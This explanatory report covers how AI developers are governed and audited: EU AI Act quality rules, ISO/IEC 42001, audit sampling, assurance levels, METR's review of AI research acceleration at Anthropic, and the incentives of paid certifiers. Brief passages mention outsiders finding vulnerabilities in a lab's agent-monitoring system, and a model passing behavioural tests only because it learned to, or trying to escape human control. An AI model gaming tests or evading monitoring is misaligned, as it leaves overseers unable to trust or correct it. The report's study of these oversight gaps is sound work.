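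| Safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models that sign it | A safety framework, evaluations, safeguards, a report on each model and oversight by the board | The developer, though the European Commission can challenge it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI and adopts the standard | An AI policy, risk and impact assessments, controls, internal audits and correction of failures | The organisation |
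| Developer's safety framework | The developer that wrote it | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests and safeguards | The developer |

Article 17 is a legal duty, and providers that ignore it can be fined. Its text, on the European Commission's *Article 17* page, ends by requiring an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The law doesn't say how to write the procedures. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC address this in EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as the first standard published in support of the Act. The law firm CMS, in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, describes the draft as turning Article 17 into controls that a company can implement and audit. A provider that follows the standard's mandatory clauses gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities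 assume it meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they find otherwise.

This presumption depends on the European Commission citing the standard in the EU's Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standards bodies adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision. Most providers do not need it yet. According to Lumenova AI's timeline of the Act, the duties for standalone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them, gives the late arrival of standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than legislators expected.

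According to CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (October 2025), "quality" here can be understood as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, but providers have considerable freedom to decide what is appropriate.

Article 17 does not apply to a company merely because it trains a general-purpose model. The Act has separate duties for such companies, and the code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers models that could cause harm on a very large scale. A developer that signs the chapter must consider four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The developer defines levels of risk, evaluates the model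 against them, decides whether the risk is acceptable and sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office. This process resembles the release decision described above, except that someone outside the company sees the reasoning.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is much broader. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and choose controls. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality, testing and information for users, and the organisation may omit any of them if it can justify doing so. The organisation must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct what went wrong. The standard sets no minimum accuracy and does not list forbidden capabilities. A careful developer and a reckless one could therefore both meet it, although an auditor would at least expect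 each to have documented what risk it considers acceptable.

Safety frameworks are often the most specific of the four about dangerous capabilities. They are also the easiest to change, because each company can rewrite its own, and publishing a framework does not prove that the developer follows it. Like the code, these frameworks concentrate on catastrophes, so a hospital could read one on cyberattacks and biological weapons without learning how often the model misses a tumour. Wrong diagnoses are more likely to come under ISO/IEC 42001, if the developer lists them among its risks, or under Article 17, if the law treats the finished medical system as high-risk.

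### Internal audit and the board

Someone inside the company has to check whether staff follow these procedures. Safety teams can't do this impartially because they wrote many of the procedures. Banks and listed companies usually have an internal audit department, which is independent of the teams it examines and reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out how an AI developer could set one up. The code of practice, they note, requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it doesn't specify who does the checking.

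Gomez and colleagues divide auditing into three layers, each of which misses something. Auditors of the model check whether dangerous-capability tests reflect its real behaviour and whether filters work under attack. Their findings are the most direct evidence, but they require scarce experts and go out of date as soon as someone finds a new way around the filters. Auditors of the surrounding systems check who can reach the model's files, whether monitoring produces alerts that staff can act on, and whether a response team can contain an incident. They can tell whether the company would notice an attack, but not how often attacks succeed. Auditors of governance check who may approve a release and whether the board hears about objections. Their audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but are also the easiest to pass on paper. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the American credit agency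 that lost personal data to hackers in 2017. It had risk registers and written incident procedures, but had not fixed a weakness it knew about.

An audit team made up of employees knows the company and can see secret material safely, but outsiders may doubt its independence. An engineer who joins the team may also have to judge controls they recently designed, so Gomez and colleagues advise a waiting period. Hiring an outside firm to do everything looks more independent, but it means sharing sensitive information with people who know less about the technology and may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture in which a chief audit executive inside the company sets the programme and brings in specialists.

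In other industries, internal auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so there could be three releases between annual audits. They consider annual reviews adequate for governance, which changes slowly, but suggest more frequent reviews for the riskiest areas. When something unexpected happens, they suggest quick reviews lasting six to eight weeks. Even a quick review would last about half the time between two releases, so auditors would do better to examine the release procedure than try to keep up with every model.

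The proposal draws on professional standards and experience in other industries, since there is little evidence that developers' existing checks cover the whole organisation. It also depends on a board that wants to know about problems. Internal auditors can tell directors that an executive ignored a failed test, but they can't make the directors act, and a founder who controls the board can ignore the report. The law or the company's constitution would have to give directors both the power to stop a release and a reason to use it.

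### Whether required management systems improve results

American meat plants offer some of the best evidence on whether such systems work. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued a rule requiring them to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant had to identify its hazards, set a limit at every point where it could control a hazard, monitor those limits and correct any failures. The department compared meat samples from before and after the change, and Coglianese and Lazer report that the share containing Salmonella fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product.

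Coglianese and Lazer caution that the figures do not control for anything else that changed in those years, so they can't show that the rule caused the whole improvement. The department had also set limits for Salmonella, so plants had to meet a performance standard as well as write a plan. *The Interplay of Regulation and Marketing Incentives in Providing Food Safety*, from the USDA Economic Research Service, tried to separate the causes statistically, using the share of samples that tested positive. It attributed about a third of the reduction to the process rules, including sanitation tasks. The other two thirds came from steps that managers chose themselves, such as buying better equipment, which market pressure and possibly the Salmonella limits encouraged. The shares varied widely among plants, and process rules accounted for at least half of the control in about a quarter of them.

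A third of the reduction is a substantial benefit for a rule that many plants followed badly. The department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44, of which 42 had not analysed their hazards completely. The department had inspectors at every plant it oversaw, but many inspectors lacked the training to judge whether a plan was good. Two of the largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Fish processors had even less supervision. An inspector came once a year and looked at one product line. About half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

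Meat plants' experience supports requiring management systems even if compliance is imperfect, but it may not fully apply to AI. The department could test meat for Salmonella to see whether the plans were helping. An AI regulator could likewise test models itself for the failures it can define. For other failures, it would be more like the fish inspector, reading records of a process it had not seen.

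Requiring firms to make plans can lead them to act, even when the law does not require them to carry the plans out. Massachusetts, for example, required firms only to plan how they could use fewer toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities had still carried out at least some of their plans. Toxic emissions in the state fell by 87% between 1990 and 1999, although many other New England states without a similar programme also did better than the national average.

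*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants and found that those in states that required such planning reduced their toxic releases by more than those in other states. This is better evidence than the Massachusetts figures because the comparison plants faced many of the same national changes. But planning can save a chemical plant money by reducing the materials it wastes. An AI developer that discovers a dangerous capability will more likely have to spend money, so it has less reason to act on its plan voluntarily.

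Private standards are harder to judge because firms choose whether to adopt them. ISO 9001, the general quality management standard on which many others build, is the best known. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching adopters with similar non-adopters. Adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and the survivors' sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching removes some differences between the groups, but well-run firms may still have been more likely to seek a certificate. These outcomes concern the company and its workers, so they don't show whether customers received products with fewer defects.

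A study of this kind would be difficult for frontier AI because a few companies make all the models, leaving no large group to compare them with. It would be more practical for the many providers that Article 17 will cover. These providers will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, who could record which ones followed EN 18286 and compare their incident rates with those of providers that met the law another way.

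## How a compliance audit of an AI developer works

In a compliance audit, an outside team reads a developer's files on its releases and publishes an opinion on whether the developer followed the rules. The team does this for people who can't read the files themselves. A hospital, for example, will never see the file on a release, but can be reassured by it only if it is accurate.

AI companies seldom let outsiders look this closely. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers share private material, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence what the assessors study and publish. The paper proposes that private auditors with deep access to confidential information check developers' claims and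 practices.

### From the criteria to the published opinion

Suppose auditors visit the developer whose model broke into eight of 20 simulated hospital networks. The developer added a filter, an executive approved the launch, and two people now review the alerts that suspicious requests trigger. The auditors first settle their criteria, the rules they will judge the company against. The developer's own rule is that a model needs extra safeguards if it breaks into at least five networks. This is a good criterion because two competent auditors would apply it the same way. If the developer's framework contains only a promise to "manage cyber risk responsibly", auditors should report that they cannot check the promise rather than invent a meaning for it.

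A developer that writes its own audit criteria can pass by writing weak ones. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply regulations and industry best practice as well as company policy, and to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. An auditor could then report that the developer followed its rule, but that the rule's threshold of five networks was too high.

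The scope sets out which models, dates and risks the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues would include deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as harmful errors, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A hospital should read the scope before the conclusion, because an audit confined to misuse would cover a ransom gang's use of a model but not a wrong diagnosis the model produces.

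The auditors and the developer then negotiate access. Auditors may need the model, training records, figures on how the company allocates computing power, minutes of meetings and time with staff. A few members of the audit team can read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The contract should also specify what happens when the developer refuses a request. If the auditors don't have to report refusals in their opinion, the developer can steer the audit by refusing requests.

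Auditors can't read everything, so they take samples. If engineers changed the filter 400 times during the year and each change needed a signed approval, the auditors might pick 60 changes at random. If they find an approval for every one, they can be fairly confident, by the 3/n rule, that no more than about 5% of the changes, or about 20 of the 400, went through without approval.

A random sample of records is good for finding common lapses but is likely to miss rare but serious ones. At 5,000 alerts a day, the developer's staff handle about 1.8 million a year. If they wrongly dismissed 50 real attacks, a random sample of 300 alerts would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Auditors therefore also choose some records deliberately, starting with the alerts that staff closed fastest, the changes engineers made at night and everything from the week before the launch.

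Interviews help explain the records. The auditors might separately ask the engineer, the engineer's manager and the executive to describe that week, then compare their accounts with the timestamps. They could ask the executive what result would have stopped the launch. An executive who can't think of one probably did not treat the approval as a decision. Staff may also mention things that left no record, such as a test someone abandoned when it began to go badly.

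The auditors then repeat the tests on which the release depended. They need not get exactly eight networks, because a model's results vary from run to run, but if they got 14, they would suspect that the developer had used weak tools. They also attack the filter with methods the developer did not try. The developer reported that 2% of attempts got past it, or about four in 200. If the auditors split each attack into harmless-looking requests and 30 of 200 attempts succeed, the 2% figure does not hold for this kind of attack.

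The developer sees the draft findings before anyone else. Brundage and colleagues would give it a formal chance to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions. For each finding, the developer should then commit to a fix, a date and a person responsible, and the auditors should return to check the fix.

One such exchange took place in public in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had argued in a risk report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, reviewed the argument and found that the evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR published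 both its original review and an updated one, so readers can see what the company got wrong and what it fixed.

The published opinion should state the scope, the conclusions, the reasoning and how much confidence the auditors have. Brundage and colleagues would let the public version leave out secrets, while the board and in some cases a regulator receive the full text. They also propose that an opinion lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true, since a new model version can make the opinion misleading within days. For our developer, the opinion might be that it followed its framework throughout the year but that the filter does not stop divided attacks, and the developer would probably publicize only the first finding.

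### Existing, operating and working

The auditors' verdict on the filter depends on whether they ask if it exists, if staff use it, or if it achieves its purpose. The developer's three main controls illustrate what evidence an auditor would need to answer each question.

| Control | It exists | It operated | It achieves its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter against break-in requests | The filter is part of the released product | Logs show that it ran on every request all year | New kinds of attack rarely get past it |
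| Executive approval | The framework names the person who decides | A dated signature precedes every launch | Bad test results lead to delays or changes |
| Review of alerts | Two employees have the job | They opened and closed the alerts | They notice attacks that auditors have planted |

An auditor can establish in an afternoon whether a control exists, and can usually sample records to establish whether it operated. Testing whether it works means attacking it or measuring results, which takes scarce technical skill that auditing firms may not have. A cheap audit is therefore likely to check only whether controls exist and whether they operated. Readers of a short certificate can't tell which of these three checks the auditors made.

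OpenAI has let outsiders run a test of the third kind. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside the company examining the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this. A check of the logs alone could have confirmed that the monitoring system existed and ran without revealing the vulnerabilities.

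### How much the auditor takes on trust

Audits that reach the same conclusion can deserve very different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed starting point for frontier AI |
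| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Gather enough evidence to rule out deception that would matter to the result | Not yet feasible |

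The levels also differ in how long auditors stay. From AAL-2 upwards, they need at least several months (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). They use that time to examine the models, interview staff and see how governance, security and risk management work in practice.

Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out deception, because at every lower level the auditors still have to take something from the developer on trust. Suppose a developer secretly trains a second, more dangerous model and gives the auditors complete, genuine records of the first. The auditors could sample those records for months without finding a contradiction. To rule out a second model, they would need to account for all the developer's computing hardware and know what each machine had been doing, using measurements the developer could not alter. Nobody can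 yet do this for a large developer without exposing its secrets or disrupting its work, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and trials to make the two highest levels possible.

AAL-4 would still not show that a model is sound, because the company's staff could truthfully report tests that missed a flaw. It would be most useful to a government that suspects a company of hiding a dangerous project.

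Honest companies and careful auditors can also reach a wrong conclusion by examining too little of the system. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". Auditors make this error if they test a model alone when customers will use it with tools. A model that can only write text may look harmless, but it may be able to break into a network once someone connects it to the internet and a code library. Auditors who test the finished product make a different mistake if they ignore security, because a thief who copies the model's files can run the model without the product's filter.

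Auditors who look only at products on sale may miss a stronger model that the company's engineers already use. That model could cause harm, or help build its successor, before any customer sees it. An audit of governance alone might confirm that the executive must approve every launch but miss that an engineer is technically able to launch without approval. Brundage and colleagues attribute such dangers to how software, computing hardware and governance interact. They accept that a single audit may cover only one of these, as long as other audits cover the rest.

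### Auditing conduct and understanding

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) is a rare detailed account of an audit of how an organisation governs AI, rather than of its models. Mökander and Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent the audit, which an independent party carried out in 2021. The company used AI to analyse medical images, search for new drugs and decide which reports of side effects its staff should read first.

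The board had published principles in November 2020, promising that the company's use of AI would be fair, explainable, secure, accountable and centred on people. Auditors could not check a principle like "fair" directly, so the company wrote a compliance document that broke each principle into more concrete statements, such as a commitment to document algorithms appropriately. It also produced a staff handbook, set up a review board for high-risk uses and created an internal advice service.

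The most serious difficulties came from the company's size. AstraZeneca employed over 76,000 people in largely independent business areas, and it let each area design its own arrangements within the principles. Each area could fit its rules to its work, but the auditors had no single set of procedures to compare with practice. Mökander and Floridi write that the main problems were keeping standards consistent, defining the scope of the audit, communicating with staff and measuring actual outcomes, and that these will not surprise management scholars.

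Such an audit can establish only so much, because outcomes are hard to measure. An auditor may confirm that the image-analysis team documented its data and sent a risky project to the review board, but still not know how many tumours the software misses. Mökander and Floridi also warn that broad agreement on a word like "fairness" can hide disagreement about its meaning, which an auditor has no authority to settle. Their study supports the claim that a large company can put itself through such an audit. It followed one company, which had volunteered, and had no comparison company, so it cannot show whether the audit improved any AI system.

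Bodkin and colleagues think auditors should also examine what staff understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. A person can approve work without understanding it, and the approval would still pass an ordinary audit.

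A proposed "comprehension audit" resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a new training method or an experiment and its conclusions, study it, and then question the people responsible, who must answer without help from AI. No one person needs to know everything, but the group must collectively understand every important aspect of the work. They need to know the design, what the code does and how they produced it thoroughly, and be familiar with the results. They are expected to explain why the model behaves as it does only as far as specialists in general can.

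If the group fails the audit, it must stop developing the audited work, and the company must hold any release that depends on that work, until the group fixes the problem. The group can appeal. A group that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything, and the company withdraws the affected releases. These consequences make the proposal stricter than most audits, which end with a recommendation.

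There is some evidence that the problem is real. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects the volume of code had grown while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well. There is less evidence for the remedy, comprehension audits. Other research suggests that people check automated work more carefully when they expect to be held accountable for it, but nobody has shown that these audits prevent flaws. Engineers might study only to pass the audit, although they would still have to read the code.

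The exemption for a model's inner workings matters most to the hospital. A team could pass the audit by explaining every line of its training code without knowing why the model sometimes misses a drug interaction.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how much an outside team can do when a company cooperates. The work concentrated on one question, so it was not a full compliance audit, but the question bore directly on one of the company's rules. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI development. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI doing research rather than,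 say, more computing power.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

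Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of its access to Anthropic as unprecedented. The access included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability and safety. METR's work came close to AAL-2 in length and depth but covered a much narrower range of risks.

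METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this substantially uncertain.

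The public part of the evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

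METR also saw informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Engineers may write code much faster but still wait as long as before for a training run to finish. An auditor who relied on interviews alone could have been wrong by a factor of six.

The access proved most useful when METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, published in August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the company's overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested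 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was literally true of the central estimate, but it hid how close the company thought it was to its own threshold, and no outsider could have found this discrepancy from the public report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

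Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. Anthropic said it removed this information because sharing it could help other developers go faster.

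That is a legitimate reason, particularly if faster progress is the danger, but it leaves readers depending on METR much as the hospital depends on the developer. The benchmark figures alone are consistent with almost no acceleration, so a reader who accepts the estimate of two is partly trusting METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR acknowledges this, and also that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Its main protection was the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on the removed material.

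Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a lighter review for METR that same autumn, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, so readers saw the full review. However, the reviewers had much less to examine. When reviewers get more access, they will often rely on more confidential material, so a larger share of their evidence will be hidden from the public.

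Government officials could see information that is left out of the public version of an audit report. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows, and Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted reports to some regulators. Either approach would let officials check the auditor's judgement without making the confidential information public.

Anthropic did not dispute the main finding. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the safety framework, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected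 from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

### What developers have to do, and what they have promised

Anthropic's cooperation was voluntary. While the work was under way, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also set conditions for evaluators, including that they should own no shares in the company they examine. Whether a client's own rules can keep an evaluator independent is part of the larger problem of who pays auditors and who supervises them.

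Companies made a wider promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could therefore keep the pledge without being audited, because an evaluator may only test a model, while an auditor would compare the company's conduct with a rule. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

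The companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before the standards are settled. This can still work, because auditors can spend the first weeks learning how a company operates. But a contract that fixes the scope and access in December may not fit the standards set in January. The commitments are also voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require this. The requirement does not by itself ensure that the audits will be thorough.

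In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for auditing. Companies seldom make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a behavioural test only because it learned in training to pass such tests. Cotra thinks outside checks are worth aiming for, but wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

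This objection is strong for the risks Cotra has in mind but weaker for others. Auditors already know how to check whether an executive signed before a launch, whether staff reported a failed test, or whether a private estimate matches a public one. METR's comparison of the two August reports shows that such checks can reveal something important. Auditors have no equivalent procedure for deciding whether a model would resist its operators. If the standards due in January require only controls that auditors know how to check, companies could meet them in full without being audited for the danger that worries Cotra most.

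## Private certifiers, who pays them and who checks them

The six companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by 31 December can choose almost anyone. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a strict auditor with no ties to it, another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both would have kept the promise. Desai runs Schellman, an American firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules would bring it business. Another commercial auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), admits to a similar interest, since rules would stop careless competitors from undercutting careful ones. But Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact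 is not enough*, does not sell audits and also objects that the accord lets developers define their own oversight.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate says

Older markets for certificates do have such rules. The international bodies ISO and IEC publish the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 but do not certify developers. A developer that wants a certificate chooses a private certification company and pays its fee. The certifier audits the developer's management system and, once the developer has fixed any serious gaps, issues a certificate for three years. The certifier makes a shorter visit each year and repeats the full audit before the certificate expires.

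Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned a certificate for its AI management system. The certificate came from Schellman, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American nonprofit. An accreditor reviews a certifier's files, watches its auditors at work and checks that it follows rules on independence. For example, a certifier may not help a client build its management system and then certify that system. Accreditors in different countries also examine one another so that a certificate from one country is recognised in others. However, certifiers pay the accreditors that examine them, just as developers pay their certifiers.

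A certificate holder may say that its management system meets the standard within a stated scope, but it may not put the certifier's mark on a product or suggest that the product itself is certified. A developer can therefore write "our AI management system is certified" on its website, but not "this model is certified", and a buyer may not notice the difference. The stated scope may also exclude the product the buyer wants.

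The standard lets the developer decide what accuracy and risk are acceptable, so the certificate does not guarantee any particular level of either. Certification outside AI can have the same limit. For example, a German certifier approved the quality system of a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares ten instruments for governing AI. It rates ISO/IEC 42001 strong on assurance and on covering the whole life of a system, but gives it no credit for evidence of real-world impact or for producing a signal that buyers can use. The paper argues that a developer could fully comply with the standard, the EU AI Act and the main American risk framework and still sell a product with no measurable benefit.

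### The case for certifying results

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want a different kind of certificate. They start from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones with the same advertising. Buyers then discount every seller's claims, and a seller who spent money on quality cannot recover it. The researchers cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Asking developers to disclose more does not solve this. Publishing a model's weaknesses helps competitors and anyone who wants to sue the developer, so developers have a reason to say little.

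Under the proposal, an independent body would examine the system in use, including the people who work with it, the safeguards around it and what happens to those it affects. The certificate would have tiers, like LEED, the four-level rating scheme for green buildings. A developer could reach the lowest tier with evidence that careful companies already collect, but would need proof of real benefit to reach a higher one. A hospital could then learn whether doctors who used a tool found more tumours, which it can't learn from a management system certificate.

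The first of the three objections they answer is that companies lack the necessary measurements. They reply that developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which someone only needs to standardise and verify. This is a good answer for the lowest tier but a poor one for the higher tiers, because they also say that no mature, widely used measures of benefit exist. A developer may also replace a model before a hospital has finished measuring what it achieved.

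They answer the objection that law has more authority than a voluntary label by saying that law should set the minimum, while certification, which can change faster, rewards companies that exceed it. They largely accept the last objection, that buyers may care more about price, and propose building the certificate into purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. SOC 2, an audit of how service companies protect customers' data, spread this way without a legal mandate, after large customers began to demand it.

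The certifier should have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, they add, but they do not say who should pay it.

### When the client chooses and pays

Suppose a certifier earns $200,000 a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If it refuses the certificate, it may lose $1 million. If a false pass has only a 2% chance of being discovered, the certifier would have to lose more than $50 million on discovery for honesty to be more profitable. At a 20% chance, a loss of more than $5 million would be enough. If the developer could not dismiss the certifier, refusing the certificate would not put this income at risk.

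Few auditors are this calculating, but the market can produce the same result even if every auditor is honest. If some are naturally more lenient and clients prefer them, the lenient ones get more work.

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, measured how much this matters. Since 1996 the state had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. The factory hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their licences every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000,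 so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these arrangements for about half of 473 factories. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other factories kept the old system, and the colleges checked a sample of them towards the end.

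Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. An invented reading in that range is convenient because it meets the limit without looking suspiciously good.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If we assume that auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit, we can also use the experiment's results for all pollutants to calculate how often a reading that passed was really within the limit.

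| | Client chose and paid | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly over the limit, per 100 | 44.3 | 38.5 |
| Readings over the limit that auditors passed, per 100 | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Chance that a reading was over the limit although the auditor passed it | 34% | 8% |

Without an audit, the regulator would have expected 44% of readings to be over the limit. Under the old system, a pass lowered that estimate only to 34%. The reform made a pass far more informative without replacing the auditors. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones.

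About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings reduces it to 0.14 or 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

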